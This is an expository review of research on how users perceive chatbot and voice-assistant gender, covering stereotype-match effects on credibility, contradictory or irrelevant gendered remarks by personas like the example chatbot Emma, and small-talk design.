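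Many of the interviewees first noticed making such associations during the interview. One woman said she had never thought of the chatbot as having an image until she was asked, but now realised she expected "something like a female figure". Lai and Tang conclude that the perception had been there all along, below awareness. That is possible, but she may instead have formed the image when they asked, and an interview can't show which happened. The same doubt applies to the experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, whose participants went into every chat looking for signs of gender.

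The gender people perceived also depended on what they were using the chatbot for. When they were coding or writing academic papers, the interviewees mostly thought of it as a tool, either genderless or slightly masculine. When they wanted comfort, they overwhelmingly thought of it as a woman. One interviewee decided to treat ChatGPT as male because she wanted advice about a man she liked and thought that "a guy understands a guy better".

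Twelve people from one generation, most of them students, are too small and narrow a sample to show how common these perceptions are. Still, their accounts agree with the emotional support study, which used a different method in a different country. People are therefore less likely to perceive a gender in a chatbot's replies when they ask about a router than when they write after a bad day, unless the router advice includes a word like "sweetie" or mentions a husband.

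## Does a chatbot seem more credible when its gender fits the task?

Users who think of the chatbot Emma as a woman may trust it less about routers than about closing a dead relative's account, because many people associate technology with men and comforting with women. A stereotype match occurs when an agent's apparent gender is the one people associate with its task. The idea that a match makes an agent more credible comes largely from a single experiment with talking computers, and later studies only partly support it.

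### The 1997 experiment and a modern repeat

Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green had 40 people learn from a computer that spoke in a man's or a woman's voice. The topics included computers and technology, and love and relationships. After a test, a second computer, also with a male or female voice, assessed how well the first had taught. The wording was the same in either voice, so only the voice could suggest a gender.

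Participants rated the female-voiced tutor as a better teacher of love and relationships than the male-voiced one, and as a worse teacher of technical subjects. Nass and Moon's 2000 review also reports that, regardless of topic, praise from the male-voiced evaluator did more to convince participants that the tutor was competent, and that they found the female-voiced evaluator less friendly even though it made the same comments. So the experiment gave evidence that a tutor seems more credible when the gender of its voice fits the topic, but also that male voices have a general advantage when evaluating others.

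Researchers did not find this matching effect again when they ran an updated version of the experiment with 85 undergraduates in California. An app called TutorBot read out ten facts on each of the same two topics, one topic in a male voice and the other in a female voice. Students then had to recognise which facts they had heard, and rated the tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability from 0 to 100. The voice's gender made no significant difference to their memory or to any rating, on either topic.

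Students who heard tutors with Castilian Spanish accents did rate them as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful, although they remembered the facts just as well. The experiment could therefore detect a bias about voices, which makes the lack of a gender effect more convincing. It still can't rule out a small gender effect, and the students may hold weaker stereotypes about women and technology than people did in 1997.

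They also rated the tutors as more competent, helpful and likeable when the topic was love and relationships, whichever voice they heard. If the researchers had tested only female voices, they might have mistaken this for a stereotype match. To avoid the mistake, a study needs both genders and both kinds of task, so that it can compare two differences:

*match effect* = (*F*₁ − *F*₂) − (*M*₁ − *M*₂)

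*F* and *M* are the average ratings of the female and male agents on a stereotypically feminine task (1) and a masculine one (2). If people simply like one topic more, both differences change by the same amount, so the match effect stays the same.

### Why the effect may apply only to feminine agents

Videira and DeAndrea asked participants to rate AI assistants on all three parts of credibility. The assistants appeared female or male and performed a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. The researchers found a match effect, even though the task mattered for only one of the agents.

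Assistants that participants perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility of all on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones. The credibility of assistants they perceived as masculine did not depend on the task. Participants also showed no overall preference for female assistants, which weakens the usual defence of female personas, that people like them better.

Stereotype matching alone doesn't predict this, because masculine assistants should then have lost credibility on feminine tasks too. *When Gender Meets Super Expertise* (2026) offers a partial explanation from research on human experts. People tend to see technology as a field for men, so a woman who speaks with great authority there violates their expectations, and they may penalise her for it. This accounts for feminine assistants' loss of credibility on masculine tasks, but not for masculine assistants' steady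 ratings. Perhaps people stereotype men as generally competent, and so give a male agent some credit in any subject but assume a female agent knows about only a few.

The experiment found no effect for masculine assistants, but there may be a smaller one that it missed. The result also concerns the gender people perceived, which the experimenters could influence but not set. People who perceive an assistant as "very feminine" may be more inclined to think in stereotypes, and so more likely to doubt a woman on a masculine task. If so, the low ratings would be partly due to differences between raters, and making the assistant less feminine would help less than the result implies.

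An earlier experiment by Baxter and colleagues suggests the same. They built a banking chatbot and a car mechanic chatbot, each in female, male and non-gendered versions. Within each role, the scripts differed only in the introduction. The researchers conveyed gender through names such as Mechanic Marie and Mechanic Mark, a picture, and pink or blue colouring. Each group of 20 people used both chatbots in one of the three versions and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

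| Chatbot | Satisfaction: banking | Satisfaction: mechanics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 3.67 | 3.21 | −0.46 |
| Male | 3.52 | 3.70 | +0.18 |
| Non-gendered | 3.89 | 4.22 | +0.33 |

Only the female chatbot did worse as a mechanic, and the interaction between gender and role was statistically significant (p = 0.007). Satisfaction isn't the same as credibility, though, and the groups were small. The gap between Marie and Mark was 0.49 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from barely above zero to nearly a full point. The study also had no stereotypically feminine role, such as childcare, so it can't show whether a female chatbot benefits when its gender fits the task.

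In the same study, people also rated the female mechanic as more feminine than the female banker, at 4.34 versus 5.10 on a scale from 1 (feminine traits) to 7 (masculine traits). A woman's name and picture may stand out more next to advice about cars. If so, a masculine task can make an agent seem more feminine, and a study that sorts agents by how feminine people found them is partly sorting them by task.

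### Arguing about politics by phone

The largest experiment measured whether an agent changed people's minds. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from a research lab at Brigham Young University, describes phone conversations between 4,300 people and AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, and the lab randomly assigned each participant a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. With human callers, researchers could hardly have separated the effect of the voice from the effect of how women and men tend to argue.

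Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive*, reports that half of the participants in the published study discussed spending on national defence, which people commonly associate with men. The others discussed aid to the poor, which people associate with women. Three questions on each issue measured their attitudes. The gender of the voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the caller was. People changed their views more on defence than on aid, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men.

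The lab's summary adds that listeners penalized female voices, but not male ones, for taking positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Videira and DeAndrea found the same asymmetry. But the lab's result applies to only some of the conversations, and comparing several subsets is more likely to turn up a difference by chance than testing one overall result. Dolan's account emphasizes the issue and the listener instead. The penalty is plausible, but it deserves less confidence than the overall finding that voice hardly mattered.

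People can be persuaded by a speaker they don't find credible. Someone may accept a good argument about defence spending from a speaker they consider ignorant, or like the speaker without changing their mind. A chatbot could therefore lose credibility on a masculine topic without becoming much less persuasive, at least when it gives reasons that people can judge for themselves.

### Warmth is easier to gain than trust

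People often rate female agents as warmer, whatever the task. In *The effect of gender stereotypes on artificial intelligence recommendations*, Ahn, Kim and Sung (2022) found that people rated a male AI agent as more competent and a female one as warmer. In *Gender Stereotyping's Influence on the Perceived Competence of Siri and Co*, Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg similarly found that users liked the female-voiced assistant more but considered it less competent.

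Not all parts of warmth contribute to credibility. *Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence* divides warmth into sociability, which is roughly friendliness, and morality, which includes honesty. The paper reports one study with avatars and one with chatbots, both about social presence, the feeling of being with someone rather than using a tool. In both, female agents seemed more sociable, which in turn increased social presence. Gender had no such indirect effect through morality.

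That benefit is limited for a designer who wants trust. A friendly agent may make a conversation feel more human without seeming more honest. Feeling human is closer to believability than to credibility. But the lack of an effect through morality doesn't prove that people judged female and male agents equally honest, because they may have seen a difference in honesty that didn't affect how present the agent felt.

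On some topics, warmth and trust do go together. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes interviews with women who used a chatbot for questions about menstrual health. One woman hesitated because she was unsure of the chatbot's gender, but felt much more comfortable once she perceived it as female. Its perceived femininity encouraged trust in some of the users. This may have as much to do with the user's own gender as with a stereotype match between a female chatbot and a very feminine topic. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) discusses evidence that people can respond better to an agent of their own gender. A woman might prefer to discuss her period with another woman without believing that women are generally better at giving medical advice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether women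 also prefer a female agent for a masculine task, and whether men prefer one for a feminine task.

### What shoppers expect

People associate many products with one gender, so online shops are a natural place to look for a match. Hoppen (2013), in *The influence of consumers' perceived fit between gender of the virtual character*, starts from the problem that shoppers can find a website anonymous, unreliable and lacking in human warmth, which a virtual character might remedy. In 2016, Beldad, Hoppen and a colleague published a study of how virtual sales agents affect the credibility of product advice, trust and the intention to buy. Customers responded more favourably when the agent's gender matched the gender associated with the product.

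In the study by Ahn and colleagues, the persuasiveness of the male and female agents depended on whether they recommended useful products or products people buy for pleasure. This is a subtler match, because neither kind of product is as obviously gendered as lipstick or aftershave. If people associate usefulness with competence and pleasure with warmth, gender stereotypes can affect how they receive a recommendation for a pair of headphones.

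Pinelli, Sarda and Bry (2023), in *How Can I Help You?*, asked people which gender would suit a chatbot instead of assigning it one. In the first study, 102 French speakers read about nine situations on banking and retail websites: three stereotypically male, three stereotypically female and three neutral. For each situation, they rated the most appropriate gender for a chatbot from 1 (male) to 5 (female), and how warm and competent it should be. In both studies, participants thought the chatbot should be more masculine in the male situations and more feminine in the female ones.

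The researchers also measured two kinds of sexism with six statements each. Hostile sexism is open antipathy, such as the claim that women seek power by controlling men. Benevolent sexism sounds kinder but still places women below men, for example by crediting them with a purity that men lack. The researchers expected participants with more sexist attitudes to rely more on stereotypes when choosing a gender, but only hostile sexism changed the strength of the effect. An average match effect may therefore combine a strong reaction from some users with little or none from others.

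These expectations don't show which chatbot people would find more credible. Pinelli and colleagues asked participants to answer on behalf of an imagined customer because people may be reluctant to admit their own stereotypes. But a woman with no such stereotype could guess that a customer buying beauty products would want a female chatbot. And someone who expects a female chatbot may be satisfied with a competent male one.

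In research on robots, Grassini and Guidi (2026) found that the gender suggested by a robot's body affected which tasks people thought it was suited to. These judgments are first impressions, and they may soon change once people see how well the robot performs.

### Why the results disagree

Some studies found no sign that an agent's gender affects trust. In *Gender and Style Effects in Voice Assistants* (Polatoğlu, 2019), 93 adults tried four assistants that differed in the gender of their voice and in whether they spoke in a friendly or an assertive style. Gender had no significant effect on ratings that included trustworthiness and persuasiveness. The assistants performed a service task, and if participants didn't associate that task with either sex, the study couldn't test whether matching gender to task makes an assistant more credible.

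The type of cue doesn't explain the conflict well. Lombard and Xu's theory ranks human-sounding voices above language, but the modern TutorBot spoke and showed no effect, while Mechanic Marie was a text chatbot with a picture and showed a clear one. How noticeable the gender is may matter more than whether it comes from a voice or an image. A pink page headed "Mechanic Marie" draws attention to the oddity of a female mechanic in a way that an ordinary synthetic voice probably doesn't. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the related argument in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* that companies should match a commercial voice agent's voice to the social context instead of looking for one that people generally prefer.

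Users don't always perceive the gender that researchers assign to a chatbot, which can make a mismatch between gender and task seem to matter less than it does. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, cite research in which people sometimes regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or something else. Suppose a mismatch lowers credibility by 0.5 points among users who perceive the assistant as a woman, but only 70 per cent do and the rest perceive no gender. A study that compares the assigned voices would find an average drop of 0.35 points. Studies probably underestimate the effect even more when the chatbot uses only text, because users may not think of a gender unless someone asks.

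Studies also disagree about which tasks are masculine. Baxter and colleagues used banking as their neutral role, while Pinelli and colleagues gave saving and investing money as an example of a situation people associate with men. A female banking chatbot could therefore count as neutral in one study and as a mismatch in the other. Some of the apparent conflict between experiments could disappear if researchers always asked their own participants how they saw the task, as Born and colleagues did with items in a job negotiation.

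Small samples are a serious problem for this kind of question. An experiment with two groups of 20 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of name or voice. With the 4,300 people in the phone experiment, a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations is enough. A match effect is even harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences, and its margin of error is twice as wide as for a comparison of two genders with the same total number of people. Small studies will therefore miss most real match effects, and those they do detect will tend to look larger than they are.

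People's ratings of an agent may not match how they treat it. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) mentions research in which female service robots satisfied people more than male ones. Yet female-labelled agents can fare worse when people have something to gain. Participants exploited them in the experiment described in Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025). Most of the evidence on stereotype match consists of ratings, which people can give without risking anything. A good behavioural measure of credibility would be whether people act on an agent's advice when a mistake would cost them money.

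### What this means for choosing a persona

A broadband company has to choose one persona for many tasks. Most of Emma's customers need technical help, but some want to close the account of a husband who has died. The table compares two patterns, using invented credibility scores on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first, each persona seems more credible when its gender fits the task and less credible when it doesn't. In the second, this happens only with the feminine persona, as in Videira and DeAndrea's results.

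| Persona and task | Both personas affected | Only the feminine persona affected |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine, bereavement | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Feminine, router | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Masculine, bereavement | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Masculine, router | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The match effect is 1.2 points in both columns. The feminine persona also leads by 0.6 points on bereavement and trails by 0.6 on routers in both. A company that cared only about average credibility would therefore make the same choice either way. The feminine persona would win if more than half of the conversations were about bereavement. More generally, in the second pattern it wins when the share of feminine tasks is greater than

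(*M* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

where *H* and *L* are the feminine persona's scores on feminine and masculine tasks, and *M* is the masculine persona's score on both. If one conversation in five is about bereavement, Emma averages 4.64 and a masculine persona 5.0.

In the second pattern, a masculine persona scores 5.0 whatever the customer asks, while Emma's score drops by 1.2 points when a customer moves from a bereavement to a broken router. This asymmetry matters because the company has to predict the mix of questions correctly to know whether Emma's persona will help. Predicting the mix is especially hard for general-purpose assistants, which may get a question about a rash and one about a tax return from the same person within minutes. The averages also treat every task as equally important. If customers who doubt Emma's router instructions ignore them and ask for an engineer, those conversations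 should count for more.

Assistants don't all need to be male. Videira and DeAndrea found the lowest credibility for assistants that seemed *very* feminine, so a company could keep a woman's name and drop the giggling and the pink. It would need to test the assistant with users, because Fadaei and colleagues found that the same instructions can make an assistant seem much more feminine with one language model than with another. A company could also give its technical line a male persona and its bereavement line a female one. That would probably raise credibility on both if the match effect is real, but it would also expose customers every day to the stereotype that men understand machines and women offer comfort.

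More credibility isn't always good for the user either. If a very feminine health chatbot gives wrong advice about a rash, the extra trust makes the mistake more dangerous. A customer who doubts Emma's correct advice about a router spends another evening without internet. Designers should want users' trust to match the quality of the advice, and a persona that raises or lowers trust depending on the topic works against that.

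The company can test whether any of these findings apply to its own customers by giving them identical router instructions under different names and counting how many customers follow the instructions. If about 60 per cent normally follow them, the company would need roughly 1,500 customers for each name to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. To measure a match effect, it would have to repeat the test with a task that customers associate with women and include far more people.

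## What happens when gendered remarks are inconsistent or beside the point?

Experiments on stereotype match usually use an agent that has one gender and sticks to the task. But Emma, the broadband company's chatbot, answers Sarah's question about her router and then mentions its husband. If Sarah later asks whether Emma is a woman, it might reply, "I'm a computer program, so I don't have a gender." Replies like these could make an agent less credible even to a user who has no stereotypes about women and technology.

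### Three kinds of fault

If Emma calls itself a married woman in one reply and denies having a gender in the next, at least one of the statements must be false, and Sarah can see that without knowing anything about software.

A chatbot's gender cues conflict if its company puts a photograph of a woman above the name Mark. The chatbot hasn't stated anything false, and a user may go by whichever cue they notice first.

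A gendered remark is irrelevant if the question didn't call for it. Sarah asked about a router, so Emma's mention of a husband would be irrelevant even if Emma were a human employee who had one.

Fixing one fault can leave another in place. The company could stop the contradiction by having Emma claim to be a married woman in every chat, but mentioning her husband would still be irrelevant to a question about a router. The faults may also affect users differently. Contradiction and irrelevance relate directly to perceived rationality. A woman's photograph above a man's name has little to do with the replies, though a user might take it as a sign of careless design.

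### From person to thing and back

In a 2009 paper in PsychNology Journal, Sheryl Brahnam explains in detail why such faults might damage an agent's credibility. People readily treat anything that talks as a person and credit it with more understanding than it has. Researchers call this the Eliza effect, after the early chatbot. People can also feel the opposite urge, to debunk the human appearance and insist that the computer is only a thing. Brahnam calls this the Weizenbaum effect, after ELIZA's creator, who spent much of his career warning against human-like programs. Western adults learn to regard talking to objects as childish, so a user who has been playing along may feel embarrassed and want to correct the mistake. Brahnam calls the resulting swing between the two views the oscillation effect.

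The agent's writers encourage users to see it as a person by giving it a favourite food, a sports team or a boyfriend. Users see a machine again when a keyword rule misfires or two parts of the program produce replies that don't fit together. Adding more human features can make this worse, because each new feature can clash with the others. Brahnam doesn't expect better technology to solve the problem, since even a perfectly fluent agent would still be claiming a life it hasn't had.

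Brahnam illustrates the swing with a user called Lena, who at first took a chatbot named Meg for a real person. Lena had a degree in information technology and was "totally embarrassed" when she realised her mistake. She then found that she could call Meg a tramp and get away with it. She also enjoyed telling Meg she loved her and hearing the same in return: "now I know she is a bot, but at least she loves me."

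Lena clearly saw Meg as both a person and a thing, but it is less clear that this did any harm. She kept talking to Meg, and we can't tell from her account whether she would have trusted its advice. Her view also changed because she found out that Meg was a program, and no contradiction or irrelevant remark seems to have prompted the change.

Brahnam's other evidence fits the argument better. In chat logs, users often reminded agents that they had no bodies, had never been born and couldn't have sex, and some got angry when an agent claimed human tastes or rights. The logs show that failed pretences annoy some people, but not how common that annoyance is among users who noticed the same pretence and didn't comment on it.

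How much a pretence matters probably also depends on the subject. Brahnam quotes a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who asked what a computer could know about chemotherapy. The student accepted that it might know the medical terms, but not that it could know what losing your hair means to a person. Knowing how to restart a router doesn't require bodily experience, so a customer could follow Emma's technical instructions without hesitation and still resent its condolences.

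### Aristotle's three grounds of credibility

Brahnam thinks designers have aimed at believability when a company that gives advice needs its agent to be credible. For a standard of credibility, Brahnam turns to Aristotle, who held that listeners trust a speaker for three qualities:

- **Good sense** covers practical intelligence, expertise and speech that suits the occasion.
- **Excellence** covers the virtues that a community respects, including telling the truth.
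- **Goodwill** means having the listener's welfare in mind.

Modern credibility questionnaires measure much the same three qualities.

Brahnam's example of a failure is a sales agent that tells customers it is a fan of the Red Sox, a Boston baseball team. Brahnam and a co-author later developed the argument in a paper about female service agents. They argue that the remark violates good sense because a computer can't support a team or cheer at a game, and because an agent meant to help with a task should keep to it. They also argue that excellence requires the agent to be truthful about being a machine. They judge Julia, the chatbot from the text-only game worlds, less harshly because it did not represent a business.

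Emma's remark about her husband fails on the same two grounds. It arguably fails on goodwill too, because "Maybe yours could take a look?" assumes that Sarah can't follow the instructions she has just received. Brahnam doesn't object to all playfulness. An agent could, for example, offer a customer a sports quiz without pretending to have a favourite team.

The remark in the baseball example is both off topic and false, and researchers would need to separate these two problems. Emma could make a remark that is off topic but true, such as "This help service opened in 2019," or one that is on topic but false, such as "I restarted my own router this morning and it worked." The first should do more damage if users mainly dislike irrelevance, and the second if they mainly dislike pretence.

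An agent can also seem truthful without being truthful. A customer who never wonders whether Emma has a husband may rate it as perfectly honest. Companies may still have a duty not to deceive their customers, but that moral argument doesn't show that customers will trust a truthful agent more.

### Contradictory self-descriptions

By 2021 the best-known voice assistants all denied having a gender. In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) compared these denials with the assistants' other replies and with how users wrote about them. They collected 39,123 online reviews and forum posts and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant. They also asked each assistant 100 personal questions, such as "Do you have kids?" Two researchers then marked every reply that expressed feelings or claimed a human activity. The pronoun figures in the table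 come from Reddit posts, the only source that covered all three assistants.

| | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to "What's your gender?" | "As an AI, I don't have a gender." | "I don't have a gender." | "I am gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish." |
| Pronouns that were "she" or "her" | 74.7% | 11.2% | 81.2% |
| Pronouns that were "it" | 19.9% | 80.5% | 10.7% |
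| Human-like replies | 22% | 47% | 12% |
| Questions left unanswered | 43% | 8% | 63% |

Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant did not claim to be women, but the rest of their design contradicted their denials. Alexa had a woman's name and only a female-sounding voice. In its guidelines, Amazon denied that Alexa had a gender identity but called it "she" in the same passage. Users followed the name and voice, mostly using female pronouns for Alexa and Siri. Google Assistant also had a female voice by default but no human name, and Reddit users mostly called it "it". The pattern was weaker in reviews on Google's app store, where "she" or "her" made up 37 per cent of the pronouns.

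The replies themselves contained very little that was stereotypically feminine. Abercrombie and colleagues compared the assistants' words with lists of male and female terms and found almost no difference. The assistants' style was only slightly closer to that of female film characters than male ones. Their pretences were about being human, as when Google Assistant joked that it was stuck inside a device and added that it liked it there.

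Siri's low score for human-like replies partly reflects how rarely it answered. If no unanswered question was counted as a human-like reply, such replies made up about 32 per cent of Siri's answers, 39 per cent of Alexa's and 51 per cent of Google Assistant's. The order is the same as in the table, but the gap is much smaller. The figures also come from personal questions, which are the most likely to prompt human-like replies, so someone who only sets timers would hear far fewer.

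These results support Brahnam's argument only in part. They show that an assistant can deny having a gender while users continue to call it "she", but not that anyone trusted it less as a result. One Amazon reviewer loved Alexa and used "her" because "she is more than just a device". That reviewer knew Alexa was a device and seemed comfortable with both views at once. Pronouns are also weak evidence of belief, since people call ships "she" too.

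Older chatbots contradicted themselves more openly. For *LGBTQ-AI?*, Edwards, Clark and Perrone (2021) interviewed five of them about gender and sexual orientation, much as they would have interviewed people. Kuki used hand-written rules, Cleverbot reused things that earlier users had typed, and BlenderBot, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were language models. The answers included unresolved contradictions and remarks that a person would be unlikely to make. GPT-3 said that it had no gender, and also that its orientation was "best described using string polytopes", which are mathematical objects. Cleverbot described its gender identity as "Distracted for being focused on something else all the time".

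Such answers are unsurprising given how these programs work. Cleverbot's replies came from many different users, so they didn't describe one person's life. A language model has learned from even more writers. But not every odd answer was a contradiction. BlenderBot called its gender "male, female, and a little bit of both", which a person whose sense of gender varied might also say.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that chatbots contradict themselves and wander off topic in ways that people don't. Their interviews show that this happened, but no users rated the answers, so we can't tell how much it mattered to them. The irrelevant answers were also replies to questions about gender, whereas Emma talks about gender when the question is about something else. All five chatbots predate ChatGPT and its standard reply that it is only a language model. A company that gives such a model Emma's persona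 could still reintroduce the contradiction.

### Conflicting cues

An experiment on conflicting cues has to vary two cues separately. For example, one version of a chatbot could have a woman's picture and a woman's name, another a man's picture and a man's name, and two more could mix them. Subtracting the average rating of the two mixed versions from the average of the two matching ones shows how much the conflict lowers ratings.

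You and Chen (2019) came close to this design. They had 120 people use one of four shopping chatbots, each with a male or female profile picture and a name that was either unisex or matched the picture. A unisex name makes the chatbot's gender less obvious, but it doesn't conflict with the picture. The experiment can therefore test whether a second cue strengthens the first, but not what happens when the two conflict.

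*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of experiments on gendered robots, describes a closer test, an experiment that varied a robot's stated gender, the gender of its personality and the type of task. Some participants therefore met a robot presented as female that behaved in a stereotypically masculine way, or the reverse. When the robot ordered a taxi, participants found the masculine personality significantly more trustworthy and predictable.

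That result concerns the personality and doesn't show that the conflict itself did harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rated the masculine personality 5.5 for trust and the feminine one 5.0, whatever the robot's stated gender. The two matching robots would average 5.25, and so would the two mixed ones. People would then be responding to how the robot behaved, and the conflict would not lower trust.

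Stronger evidence that conflicting cues can reduce trust comes from an experiment that didn't involve gender. Eighty people talked with an animated face that was either human or visibly artificial and had either a human or an artificial voice. When the face and voice didn't match, people took longer to judge the agent and trusted it less. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* similarly found that adding human-like cues doesn't always make a text agent seem more human. Nonverbal cues alone, for instance, made it seem less human.

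A woman's face above a man's name may not have the same effect. An artificial voice coming from a human face is strange in a way users have probably never encountered, whereas they have met people whose names or manners didn't fit their expectations of women and men. Users can also resolve the conflict by ignoring one of the cues. In the experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, the participant who relied on a chatbot's knowledge of martial arts rather than its feminine style gave no sign of finding it incoherent.

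### When gender takes over the reply

The best evidence about irrelevant gendered content comes from interviews about ChatGPT. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write stories in February 2024 about a person buying a car, getting through college, applying for jobs or simply having experiences. They requested versions of each story for "a person", "a man", "a woman" and "a non-binary person", meaning someone who doesn't identify simply as a man or a woman. They generated ten stories for each of the 16 prompts, then showed a selection to 25 people: nine who were non-binary or transgender, eight women and eight men.

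The stories about non-binary characters often focused on their being non-binary. In one, a character called Jordan admired a car's ability to meet diverse needs, "a reflection of their fluid identity". One of the most common difficulties in these 40 stories was other people misgendering the character. One male participant said the emphasis was "way more on the non-binary part than, you know, buying the car". A woman made the same complaint about a job application that focused on the character's identity and ignored their strengths for the job. Several non-binary participants found the stories condescending, while two of the men saw nothing wrong with them.

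These complaints are about relevance, so the interviews are unusually close to Emma's case. But the prompts had named the character's gender, so gender was somewhat relevant to the stories, and participants mostly objected to how much space it took up. Sarah never mentioned gender when she asked about her router, so the case against Emma's remark is clearer. When the prompt left out gender, participants from all the groups still had complaints, describing some of the stories about "a person" as generic or vague.

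Gaba and colleagues also measured trust in ChatGPT before and after the interviews. Participants rated its performance, such as whether it was reliable and competent, and its morality, such as whether it was ethical and transparent. Trust fell significantly. The stories may have contributed, but so may the interviews, in which participants spent about an hour answering questions about bias and errors. Some may have guessed that the interviewer expected them to become more sceptical. No comparison group read stories without the gendered material, so the fall can't be attributed to that material, and the researchers draw no causal conclusion.

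Non-binary participants made some of the harshest criticisms of the stories, yet they trusted ChatGPT's performance more than the women did. Each group had only eight or nine people, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Still, it suggests that a reader can find a reply insulting and think the system competent.

Other research suggests why an irrelevant remark might lower users' opinion of the rest of an answer. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models in three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and bias, although the forms asked about separate criteria. If Sarah judges answers this way, the mention of a husband could make her doubt the router instructions. Similarly, one person interviewed by Gaba and colleagues sometimes suspected an error because "that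 was a weird way to say it".

However, Oliveira and colleagues also found that as the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted well-written answers that were wrong. Users may therefore hardly notice a smoothly written remark about a husband. Neither finding is about gendered remarks, so both apply to Emma only by analogy.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run, but comparing Emma's usual reply with a plain one wouldn't be enough. The remark is irrelevant and false, but in it Emma also calls itself hopeless with gadgets, and users might rate it lower for that alone. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving everyone the same router instructions and varying the final sentence. The ratings in this table are invented.

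| Added sentence | Main change from the row above | Competence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.6 |
| "I'm a Red Sox fan." | Irrelevant and false | 5.3 |
| "I'm hopeless with gadgets, so I leave this to my friend." | Admits incompetence | 4.6 |
| "I'm hopeless with gadgets, so I leave this to my husband." | Adds the gender stereotype | 4.5 |

An experimenter who compared only the first and last versions would find a drop of 1.1 points and might attribute all of it to the stereotype, which accounts for only 0.1 in this example. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the experimenter would need roughly 1,600 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. About 175 per version would be enough for a difference of 0.3.

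The real numbers could be quite different. A stereotype might lower ratings by much more than 0.1 points among users who find it offensive, and not at all among those who share it. The experimenter should therefore measure goodwill as well as competence, and ask users about their attitudes before the chat.

### The case for small talk

Some designers have argued that remarks outside the task make an agent more credible. Cassell and Bickmore (2000), in *External Manifestations of Trustworthiness in the Interface*, point out that people use greetings, small talk and stories about themselves to decide whether to trust a stranger. A good salesperson, for example, makes small talk before asking about a customer's income. At MIT, Cassell and Bickmore built Rea, an animated estate agent that talked with people about their housing needs, and programmed it to make small talk to build trust.

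Rea kept a running score of how friendly the conversation had become. Each topic required a minimum score, which was higher for sensitive topics such as money. If the score was too low, the program made small talk before asking about the topic. It also gave priority to remarks that followed from the current topic, so it could move from the weather to the weather in Boston and then to property in Boston.

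In one conversation, Rea apologised for its voice, which it called "some engineer's idea of natural sounding". A little later it said it had been so exhausted at a meeting that it started to lose its voice. This claim implied that Rea was human and contradicted its earlier remark, so on Brahnam's account it should have provoked the user to debunk it. Instead the user replied "I bet!" and went on to discuss apartments. The designers chose this conversation as an example, and the user was one of the laboratory's sponsors, so it shows only that such a remark doesn't always cause trouble.

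Cassell and Bickmore also ran an experiment in which Rea interviewed people and showed them two virtual apartments. In the preliminary results, people found Rea more competent, reliable and knowledgeable when it made small talk than when it kept to the task. This is evidence against the idea that remarks outside the task make an agent seem less sensible. But the article doesn't report the size of the effect or the number of people, and Rea's small talk wasn't about gender.

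Rea's small talk was also relevant to the conversation. Its remark that Boston had become more expensive led naturally into asking what the user could afford, whereas Emma's remark about her husband doesn't lead to anything. Cassell and Bickmore distinguish their method from "cute small talk-like behaviors in other systems" because Rea's remarks responded to the user and served the purpose of the conversation. Brahnam credits their work with showing goodwill but objects that it still depends on an invented character.

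Differences in users' tasks may explain much of the remaining disagreement. *Mind the Style* (2026) cites earlier research in which a friendly, informal style increased social presence but could seem unsuitable when users had a very specific goal. For example, someone looking for a home expects a conversation, while someone whose connection keeps dropping probably wants instructions.

The argument for a consistent persona has somewhat different support from the argument for small talk. *Mind the Style* also cites evidence that how human an agent seems depends less on warmth than on clarity, consistency and precise language. This supports making Emma's statements agree with one another, but the evidence is more about how human an agent seems than about whether users rely on it.

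*The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) offers a useful design for testing consistency directly. In its experiment, 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept one style or adapted its style to the user at each turn. Researchers could do the same with gender by comparing an Emma that always describes itself as a woman with one that sometimes denies being one. They would also need an Emma that always says it has no gender, to tell whether users valued the consistency or simply liked the female persona. A consistent persona can still be sexist, for example if Emma mentioned its helpless dependence on its husband in every chat.

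In some conversations, users want to know the agent's gender, as one user of the menstrual health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* did. Another user doubted that the chatbot was human, because "a human being couldn't type this fast". Users often checked its early answers elsewhere, and trusted it more after finding that the answers were right. A customer could similarly test Emma's advice by restarting the router, and would soon know whether it worked.

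## How do people treat chatbots they take to be female, and how do the chatbots answer abuse?

Users who take Emma to be female may judge and treat it differently. Some will flirt with it or insult it sexually, and Emma's replies may affect whether they think this is acceptable.

### Sexual talk and insults

In *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) analysed logs of people's conversations with nine chatbots. Three looked female, three looked male and one looked like a robot. The other two had no visible form, but one presented as female and the other as male. To find abuse in the logs, they compiled a dictionary of English sexual slang and derogatory terms.

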